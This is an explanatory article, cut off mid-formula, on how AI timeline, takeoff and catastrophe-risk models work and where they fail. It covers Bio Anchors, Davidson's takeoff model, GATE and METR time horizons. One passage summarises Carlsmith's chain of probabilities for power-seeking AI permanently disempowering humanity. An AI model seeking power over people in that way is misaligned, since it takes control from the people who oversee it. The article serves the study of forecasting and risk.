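# How calculators and scenarios for AI risk and timelines are built, and how far to trust them

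## What these tools calculate

AI timeline models and risk calculators use assumptions about artificial intelligence to calculate a date, a probability or an amount of damage. Some run on public web pages, where a visitor can change an assumption, such as how fast computing power grows, and see how the answer changes. Scenario exercises are a related tool in which people write out or act out one way events could go and ask what they would do, without settling on a number.

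People build such tools partly because the obvious alternatives, historical frequencies and expert opinion, are poor. We have no record of earlier civilisations handling advanced AI, and experts disagree with each other and contradict themselves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost all cognitive work) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A model doesn't settle such a disagreement, but it makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can find and change them.

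### Four kinds of tool

A timeline model estimates the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. A takeoff model estimates the time between two such levels, such as from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). The AI Futures Model, which extrapolates from benchmark trends, estimates both. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. An older example is the Full Takeoff Model by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for it and put it online with a "playground" where visitors enter their own numbers, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

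Tools that estimate the probability of a catastrophe usually break it into a chain of claims, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six claims. The first is that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build highly capable AI that plans strategically (65%), and the last is that humanity's permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying all six gives about 5%. This figure covers the whole period up to 2070 and doesn't indicate whether the danger falls in 2035 or 2065. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the same argument into an interactive model.

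A developer about to release a system has a narrower problem, estimating how much harm other people could do with it. Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that this measures a source of risk, not the risk itself. Their method estimates the yearly damage from one type of attack twice, once for attackers with little or no AI and once for attackers who have it. In an invented example, 200 groups each try five attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI system raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $30 million, and the extra $10 million is the risk the system adds. The rise in the success rate is an example of uplift, the amount by which AI assistance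 improves someone's speed or chance of success.

The method is new. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack and advised readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers yet.

People use scenarios and exercises to work out what they would do if a particular future happened. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, recommends using them alongside forecasting, because a planner can check a policy against several plausible futures without first predicting which one will happen.

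In practice, these kinds of tool use one another's results as inputs. Carlsmith's first probability, 65%, is a timeline forecast that he took from outside his argument and invited readers to replace. A scenario can likewise start from a date produced by a timeline model.

### From a question to an answer

The builders of these tools follow much the same steps: they define an outcome, choose a structure, set the inputs, run the model, test it and interpret the result. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a model small enough to show all of these steps. Thomas Kwa built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

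Kwa's outcome is the date at which AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. A small change in the wording of an outcome can move the date. For example, the December 2025 post on the AI Futures Model introduces the automated coder as a replacement for the whole coding staff, but a footnote tests only whether AI coders alone would be as productive as human coders alone. When AI passes that test, a mixed team might still be more productive than either.

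Kwa's model has eight parameters, the input numbers that a user or author can change, and the AI Futures Model has 33. Structural assumptions, the choices about which quantities a model contains and which equations link them, are harder to notice and dispute than parameters. For example, Kwa deliberately chose a curve on which the automated share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it. No setting of his eight parameters can therefore produce a date for full automation, and 99% has to stand in for it. The corresponding curve for coding in the AI Futures Model levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of ability and a date for full automation can exist.

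Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. One is that in January 2026 AI could automate between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks. The AI Futures Model bases some values on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

Kwa ran the model on many combinations of inputs and got a median date in 2032. He then did a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see which affect the output most. The two with the largest effect were how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and how much extra ability it takes to automate more of the work. He also wanted to do a backcast, which means running the model from an earlier date and comparing the result with what happened. He thinks this is probably not feasible, because the model is about automation and there was hardly any before 2025.

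Kwa puts little weight on the exact year. He puts more on the finding that a model with a quarter of the large one's parameters supports broadly the same conclusions. The two models share some assumptions, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

The other tools use slightly different steps. Carlsmith's run is a single multiplication, and in a scenario exercise the participants' decisions replace the equations.

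### One calculation, run many times

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs 4 to 8 more doublings of some ability before it can do a certain job, and that each doubling takes 4 to 7 months. The simplest model is:

months to wait = number of doublings × months per doubling

The two quantities on the right are the parameters. The structural assumption is that they multiply, which holds only if every doubling takes the same time. With both at the middle of their ranges, the wait is 6 × 5.5 = 33 months. With both at their lowest, it is 4 × 4 = 16 months, and with both at their highest, it is 8 × 7 = 56 months.

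A range of 16 to 56 months isn't much help by itself because it doesn't show which waits are more likely. To estimate that, the forecaster needs a distribution for each parameter, which describes how probable the different values are. The simplest choice is a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely, including fractions of a doubling.

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the same calculation many times. Each time, a computer draws a number of doublings and a doubling time at random, multiplies them and records the answer. One draw might be 5.0 doublings at 6.4 months each, which makes 32 months. The next might be 7.5 doublings at 4.2 months each, which makes 31.5 months. Epoch AI's website reports 10,000 such draws for the far larger Full Takeoff Model.

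With enough draws, the forecaster can sort the answers and find the median, the value with half of the results on each side, which here is about 32 months. The middle 80% of the answers runs from about 23 to about 45 months. That is much narrower than 16 to 56, because a very long wait requires an unlucky draw on both parameters at once.

But this narrowing assumes that the two draws are independent, and they may not be. If the job turns out to be harder than expected, it may take more doublings, and each may also take longer. When the two parameters rise and fall in step, the median hardly changes, but the middle 80% widens to about 19 to 51 months. People who build real models also have to choose whether to link their inputs. Kwa drew his basic inputs independently, from triangular distributions, which make values near a chosen peak the most likely. The AI Futures Model links some of its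 inputs, so a simulation with fast progress in coding also tends to have fast progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments.

The result also depends on the model's structure. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and the pace stays constant, six doublings take 33 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 26 months, and if each takes 10% longer, about 42. Ten million more draws from the original model would not have shown this, since every draw would have used the same equation.

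The deepest problem is that the calculation doesn't test whether doublings are the right thing to count. It assumes that AI can do the job once some measured ability reaches a certain level. If the job also needs a skill that the measurement leaves out, the simulation will still produce a neat range, but AI could be unable to do the job even after eight doublings.

Forecasters who use real data also have this problem. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model counts doublings of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wrote in the December post that he wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month at 80% success or one of a hundred years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart. At 5.5 months per doubling, the difference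 shifts the forecast by more than four and a half years. Kwa goes further and suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to support the forecast. He points to one parameter, which controls whether later doublings come more easily than earlier ones, that could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model leaves the time horizon out.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

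"AI will be able to do this job in about 33 months" is a forecast. It is meant to describe what will probably happen, taking into account everything that might interfere. Adding "if doublings keep taking 4 to 7 months" makes it a conditional forecast, which can be sound even if the condition fails next year.

Most timeline models produce conditional forecasts, even when the headline leaves out the condition. Kwa's 2032 estimate assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at about current rates. He also expects any reasonable model to show superhuman AI researchers before 2036, *unless* progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. An unconditional forecast also requires estimating how likely the condition is to hold and how likely the outcome is if it doesn't. If, to use invented figures, the chance of such AI by 2036 is 80% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and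 a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. A reader who quotes 80% as the overall probability is assuming that there will be no slowdown.

Climate researchers had to define terms like "scenario" and "forecast" earlier, and their definitions work well for AI too. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no probability attached. It also treats plausibility and comprehensiveness as separate properties. Each date or name added to an AI scenario is one more thing that could turn out otherwise, even though such details can make the story feel more probable than a sketch. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, defines a forecast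 as a projection that someone has labeled "most likely".

Some AI work does not fit neatly into these categories. *AI 2027*, a detailed story with dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in form, but they have since compared it with events and used the result to adjust their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that if events continue at roughly 65% of the story's pace, the automated coder arrives in 2028. This is a legitimate use of a scenario, but it goes beyond what the IPCC's definition would allow.

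### The model's output and its author's view

Even a model's unconditional forecast may differ from what its author believes. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another author of the AI Futures Model, ran it with his own parameter values and got a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but his overall view was mid-2032. He chose the later date mainly because he thought the model probably had mistakes and limitations that nobody had found yet, and because it didn't properly represent the chance that AI developers would run short of useful training data. He also moved back the date by which he was 90% confident of an automated coder, from 2062 to 2085.

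Lifland had some grounds for this. He had made the same kind of correction to the group's previous model, moving the date for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, from December 2028 to 2030. By late 2025 he thought the corrected date looked closer to the truth. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, though, and his corrections don't all point towards slower progress. The model put the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years at 43%. He raised it to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

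Kokotajlo used the same model with different parameter values and got 2029, which he adjusted to 2030. So by the end of December one model had produced four dates for the same milestone, and a newspaper could have quoted any of them as the AI Futures Model's result. By April 2026 Lifland's median had moved to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, in large part because both now thought time horizons were doubling faster.

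An adjustment of this kind is harder to check than the model underneath it. Readers can rerun the equations with another doubling time, but they have no similar way to test Lifland's sense of how many mistakes remain. When a reader asked why the two men's dates differed, the reply on the AI Futures Project's blog listed several parameters and gave, as a guess at the biggest factor outside the model, "a pure vibes-level difference" over how soon progress in coding agents would get there.

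## Timeline models built on computing power

Some timeline models forecast computing power rather than AI ability directly. Their builders assume that some amount of computation would be enough to train an AGI, estimate that amount, and work out when a developer could afford it. They count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. To account for progress in methods, they use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, the same number of operations counts as twice as much effective compute.

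Epoch AI's visual guide to the best-known of these models explains that they use computation because it is a concrete quantity that can stand in for the vaguer question of when the AI will arrive. This requires a large structural assumption, that roughly the methods we already have would produce the AI if given enough computation.

### The basic calculation

The forecaster needs the gap between the effective compute that AGI requires and the effective compute of today's largest training run, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the largest run grows by the same factor every year, then:

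years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, the largest training run in 2020 used 10^24 FLOP, and effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by log10(2.5), or about 0.4, orders of magnitude per year, so it would close the gap in about 30 years, around 2050.

The forecast date is fairly insensitive to the size of the gap. Each extra order of magnitude adds only two and a half years, so a forecaster who is wrong about the requirement by a factor of 1,000 is wrong about the date by seven or eight years. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. The same gap takes 40 years to close at 2 times a year and 20 years at 4 times a year.

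The growth factor is the product of three others: improvement in software, improvement in the FLOP that a dollar buys, and growth in spending on the largest run. Suppose software and hardware each double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Together they give growth of 1.74 times a year, and with flat spending the 12 orders of magnitude would take 50 years. For total growth to reach 2.5 times a year, spending must also grow by 44% a year. Over 30 years, spending would rise about 50,000-fold, turning a $2 million training run into a $100 billion one. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so serious versions of the calculation let growth slow once spending becomes a noticeable share of the economy.

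### Biological Anchors

Cotra (2020) made this approach well known with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a model usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The main difficulty was estimating how much computing power it would take to train such a system, since nobody had done it. Cotra based her estimates on biology, the one place where general intelligence has already appeared, and gave each a weight.

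| Anchor | How it sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to months or years | 15% |
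| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept back the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The anchors are a very long way apart. Cotra's estimate for the first 30 years of a human life is about 10^24 FLOP, and for evolution it is about 10^41. Most of the weight sits between them, on the three neural network anchors, which come from a short calculation:

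training compute = compute to run the model for one second × seconds per training example × number of examples

The first term comes from estimates of the brain, and the last from the observed relation between a model's size and the data it needs. The middle term, the horizon, is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month adds about five orders of magnitude to the computing power needed, which takes more than twelve years to reach at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year. Much of the forecast therefore depends on whether AI can learn long tasks by practising short ones, which can't be determined from brain measurements.

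Cotra converted these weights into dates by comparing the whole distribution of requirements with the compute she projected for each year. As an invented example, if developers could afford 10^30 effective FLOP in 2035 and a quarter of the distribution lay below 10^30, the chance of transformative AI being affordable by 2035 would be 25%.

Her supply-side projections were simple trends, which Tom Davidson summarises in a later report for Open Philanthropy. The number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Software efficiency also doubles about every 2.5 years, which Davidson calls conservative because measurements in particular fields suggest one to two years. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to about $200 billion and then grows by only 3% a year.

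The blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and Davidson puts the model's median at 2053. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the exercise worthwhile. He defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and that title seems a fair description of what the anchors can do. They give reasons to think that the computation required lies somewhere between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution, but Cotra set the weights within that range by judgement.

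### The Full Takeoff Model

Bio Anchors assumes that AI has no effect on anything until transformative AI arrives, so software and hardware improve at the same steady rate whether AI can do none of the research or nearly all of it. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) starts from Cotra's distribution of requirements but drops that assumption.

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Tasks meet this standard if organisations would profit from automating them and could do so within a year by making it a priority. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson defines takeoff as the time it takes for this share to rise from 20% to 100%.

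The central new parameter is the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than for 20%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, so if full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, 20% needs 10^32. He averages over evidence that he calls weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests about two. If AI can do the first 20% of tasks after short-horizon training but needs long-horizon training for the rest, the gap is more than five. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude possible.

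The model then runs as a loop. At each step it:

- multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run
- converts that into a share of tasks that AI can automate
- works out how much faster research and the economy go with that much automation
- uses the extra research and money to set software, hardware and spending for the next step

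Human investment is one of two things that speed up the loop. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it can automate 6% of tasks. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then triples every year until it reaches a cap, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, and hardware research spending grows by 17% a year, up from about 4%.

The other is automation. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can then do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit total output. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 20% by between 1.25 and about 2.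 He applies the same reasoning to research, where the result also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Davidson reports the length of takeoff at several stages of complexity, so readers can see what each part of the model contributes. With human investment alone, closing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year takes 8 years. Adding bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years, and adding automation then shortens it to 5. In his Monte Carlo simulation, the median falls to about 3 years. One reason is that he discards draws in which AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which shrinks the typical gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The other is that some draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

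People quote several different dates for full automation from this model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical account on the model's website, gives its own simulation results, separate from those in the report.

| Date | Years from 20% to 100% | What the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 2044 | about 5 | One run with Davidson's best-guess inputs, in the Open Philanthropy report |
| 2043 | 2.9 | Median of 10,000 random runs, in the same report |
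| 2045 | 3.6 | Median of the random runs in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* |
| 2040 | about 3.5 | The headline result as a critic of the model later gave it |

The 2040 figure probably comes from a best-guess run that includes one more trade-off: an AI too small for a task can sometimes do it anyway if it gets much more computing time to work on it. Davidson found that including this trade-off brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. The medians in the two sets of random runs differ by about two years, far less than the spread within either set. The report's simulation gives a 10% chance of full automation before 2030 and a 20% chance of it after 2070.

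Davidson's model puts the median at 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors' 2053. When he reran the simulation with a lower median training requirement, about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, he got late 2033. Changing the one input he had borrowed therefore moved the date about as much as everything he had built around it. The training requirement also ranked first, and the FLOP gap second, in his sensitivity analysis of the parameters that affect takeoff speed.

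He says the model leaves out data, delays in putting AI to work, sudden jumps in ability, and any explanation of investors' behavior. After using his judgment to adjust for some of these omissions, he kept a median takeoff of three years but widened the range. He gave a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

### A critic reads the code

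One critic used the model's online playground to test what happens if the hardest tasks are harder to automate than assumed but the easier ones are not. The critic raised the requirement for 100% automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widened the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements from four orders of magnitude to seven, which left the 20% requirement at 10^32. The model then had AI automating 6% of tasks, and investors waking up to AI's potential, about two and a half years earlier, even though nothing in the changed assumption suggests that early automation is easier.

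The cause is in the way the code fills in the other thresholds. It takes the seventh root of the FLOP gap as a unit and divides the requirement for full automation by powers of it:

| Share of tasks automated | Requirement for full automation divided by |
|---|---|
| 50% | unit^4 |
| 20% | unit^7 |
| 10% | unit^8.5 |
| 5% | unit^9.5 |
| 0% | unit^10.5 |

The unit rises from about 3.7 with a gap of 10^4 to 10 with a gap of 10^7. In the example, the 20% threshold stays at 10^32 because the two changes cancel there, but below 20% the effect of the larger unit is stronger and the thresholds fall. The 6% threshold, which the code finds by interpolation, drops from about 5 × 10^30 FLOP to 5 × 10^29. A visitor who widens the gap only to make the last tasks a thousand times harder therefore also makes the 6% mark about ten times easier to reach, without changing any setting for it.

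The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% are fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. In the rewritten version, the same change in belief doesn't move the early milestones, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. The critic also tested the opposite belief, that a clever trick would take AI from 20% to 100% with almost no extra compute. Full automation then came a little over a year earlier in Davidson's version and 3.4 years earlier in the rewritten one.

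Davidson commented on the critique before it appeared and defended his version. He argued that if tasks are bunched closely together in difficulty above the 20% mark, then, other things equal, we should expect them to be bunched below it too. The critic accepted that this counts against the rewritten code, which treats the two ranges as unrelated, but replied that the gap is a separate parameter because the bunching might differ. Davidson's code also doesn't quite match his own report, which says he expected the gap between roughly 1% and 20% to be at least about as big as the gap between 20% and 100%. The code makes the distance from 0% to 20% half as big. Adjusting the critic's version to match Davidson's report brings full automation forward by a little over two years.

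A shift of two or three years is small for a model with a range of many decades, so the coding choice doesn't make Davidson's dates much less reliable. It matters more for people who use the model to explore their own views, because they can change an assumption without meaning to.

The critic's broader objection concerns what can be concluded from the model's outputs. Davidson concludes that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because a wider gap puts useful AI to work sooner. This is true in the model if everything else stays fixed, but whatever makes takeoff slow in reality may also change other inputs. If takeoff is slow because many tasks are hard to automate, those tasks probably also hold back research more, and giving a smaller model extra thinking time may not be worthwhile. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the research bottleneck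 and removed the thinking-time trade-off together, takeoff became slower and AGI came later. Davidson's conclusion therefore needs an argument that the inputs are independent, and that argument has to come from outside the model.

The two also disagreed about jobs that don't exist yet. Davidson suggested that a user who expects new kinds of work to appear can strengthen the bottleneck and count the new tasks in the requirement for AGI. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, which the model is supposed to estimate. The critic seems right, and the problem would be hard to fix by changing the model's inputs.

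### GATE

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand. Epoch AI's GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead has a planner choose it. The paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household and looks ahead indefinitely. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

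∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c) dt

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the satisfaction it brings, g is population growth and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. A planner who foresees full automation will give up consumption now to reach it sooner.

Effective compute C changes according to:

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

S is software efficiency, H is the computing capacity a dollar of hardware buys, I is investment in hardware after frictions, and δ is the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, around 30% a year. Better software gets more out of every installed chip, while better hardware only helps with new purchases.

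The planner also splits this compute between training and use. Training adds to the largest run and widens the set of tasks that AI can do. Running the trained model supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. Extra computing time can partly replace training, so the paper defines an AI's capability E as:

E = C_T × i^(1/m)

C_T is the size of the largest training run, i is the multiple of normal computing time that the AI may use on a task, and m is between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a run of 10^30 FLOP with 100 times the usual computing time gives the same capability as a run of 10^31 FLOP with the usual time. Because i is capped, extra computing time on a task can't make up for a model that is far too small.

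Capability then determines the share f of tasks that AI can automate:

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × (1 − log10(T/E) ÷ Δ)

T is the compute needed for full automation, f0 is the share of tasks already automated at the start, and Δ is the FLOP gap, an idea taken from Davidson. The formula applies while E is within Δ orders of magnitude of T. If, for illustration, f0 is 10%, Δ is 4 and E is two orders of magnitude short of T, AI can automate 55% of tasks. GATE uses a straight line between the start and T, which avoids the seventh-root problem but is just as much an assumption.

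Output depends on a combined measure of all the work done, W, together with capital K, a fixed resource such as land F, and a constant level of general technology A:

Y = A × W^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

W combines the tasks so that a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of another. With the default settings, W would rise by a factor of 2.9 if AI supplied unlimited labour on half of the tasks and human labour on the rest stayed the same. If capital also stayed the same, output would only double.

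The paper's frictions stop the planner from buying unlimited chips at once. Costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion. With the default steepness and a one-year adjustment period in the cost formula (a value chosen here for the arithmetic), adding 10% to the world's computing stock in a year costs 16% more than the list price, and doubling it in a year costs 3.75 times the list price. Hardware and software efficiency also have ceilings, and the heat computers give off limits the total stock.

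Even so, the planner may invest more than 10% of world output in computing, according to the announcement that accompanied the paper, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). That is about 50 times the level at the time. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. With the default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions.

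The planner's foresight is probably a large part of the reason. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation needs and that the payoff will come, which no investor knows. Two optional settings weaken this. One makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors can copy their results. The other makes the planner assign some probability to automation stalling at, say, 60% of tasks, and revise it as evidence comes in. But GATE always ends in full automation, even with the second setting on, so it can show how doubt affects investment but not whether the doubt is justified.

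The paper lists other limits, which bias its results in different directions. The model leaves out data, so automation may come too early. It also lets software workers replace people in every task, including physical ones that would need robots, which makes its projections too fast. But general technology never improves in the model, so AI doesn't speed up science outside computing, which makes growth too slow. Workers who lose a task to AI either move to another immediately or never work again. The model represents all progress in methods with a single efficiency number, which doesn't separate doing old tasks more efficiently from doing new ones. That number also leaves out delays in moving data between chips, which could severely limit training runs somewhere above 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP.

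Some inputs are close to guesses. The paper calls the ceiling on software efficiency "highly speculative" and allows values from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level. The default is 10,000 in the paper's table but 100,000 in the text below it, so reproducing a result requires checking which value the online version uses.

Because a planner replaces competing companies, GATE also has no wages, prices or interest rates. The authors regret this partly because market prices reflect investors' expectations, and they could have compared the model with those prices before the automation it describes takes place.

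## Timeline models built on benchmark trends

Nobody can measure in advance how much computation AGI would take to train, so some forecasters work from the benchmark scores of existing AI systems instead. They find how fast a score is rising and extend the trend to the score they think a certain ability requires. The AI Futures Project's models take the current score and growth rate from METR's time horizon, so their forecasts depend on the quality of that measurement.

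### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with METR's latest measurements, describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR has a suite of over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

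One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and b is 0.86, the agent succeeds on 93% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks. At this value of b, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly what METR found in its first report. GPT-5 came close to that ratio, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

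A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

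METR then plots each system's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's researchers chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They also rejected a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings.

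The measured growth rate depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. A chart by the writer Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's enlarged task suite, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for systems released in 2024 and 2025. Ten doublings take about 62 months at the slowest of these rates and 35 months at the fastest.

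Some critics doubt that the straight line on METR's chart is much of a discovery. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new system that solves one more task than its predecessor is almost certain to continue the trend. That may explain some of the line's smoothness, but not its slope, which depends on how many more tasks each year's systems solve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes another oddity, noticed by Kokotajlo, in which a system gets better at some group of tasks and ends up with a *shorter* horizon. For example, extra successes on short tasks can make the fitted curve steeper, so that it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. He guesses that such problems make little difference in practice.

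### How long a horizon is long enough?

The target horizon is harder to defend than the trend, because no system has reached it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the write-up of the AI 2027 timelines model, forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. It defines this as AI that a company could use to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same METR data and definition, but one chose a target horizon about 80 times as long as the other's.

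Lifland thought that an AI should be able to automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently do real tasks that take the best people six months. He thought anything under a week was very unlikely to be enough. He then raised the six-month target to ten working years of 2,000 hours each, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years, to account for differences between real work and METR's tests. METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones, especially because they give quick feedback, and the people it times are neither the world's best programmers nor familiar with the code. When METR had its contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code.

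Jurkovic started from the people instead. By METR's own test, the humans it timed have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they too fail many of the longer tasks. An AI could therefore outperform people at a lot of coding well before it reached a horizon of years. Jurkovic set a range of 16 to 4,000 hours and treated it as lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The median of such a distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends:

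√(16 × 4,000) ≈ 253 hours, or about 1.5 working months

So the headline target of 1.5 months comes entirely from two guesses about what would be surprisingly low and surprisingly high.

Both forecasters required 80% reliability. They reasoned that an AI with skills as well-rounded as a human workforce's would need a little under 50%, since people also often fail or run over time. They thought the uneven systems of 2025 might need more than 90%. They chose 80% partly because METR already published that figure.

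Raising the target is a crude way to allow for what a benchmark leaves out. Lifland preferred the group's other model, which sets a lower horizon and adds time for each missing ability. His median estimates were 3 months for handling large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for handling several connected projects, 1.7 for the specialised work of AI companies, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These add up to 24.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Estimating each gap separately makes disagreements easier to find. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months for working without ready-made tests, compared with Lifland's 6. But all of these numbers are guesses about systems that didn't exist yet.

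### The AI 2027 curve

The simpler model uses the horizon alone. Its starting point is 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, a judgement that falls between the long-run trend of about seven months and the faster recent ones. The number of doublings needed is:

n = log2(target ÷ 15 minutes)

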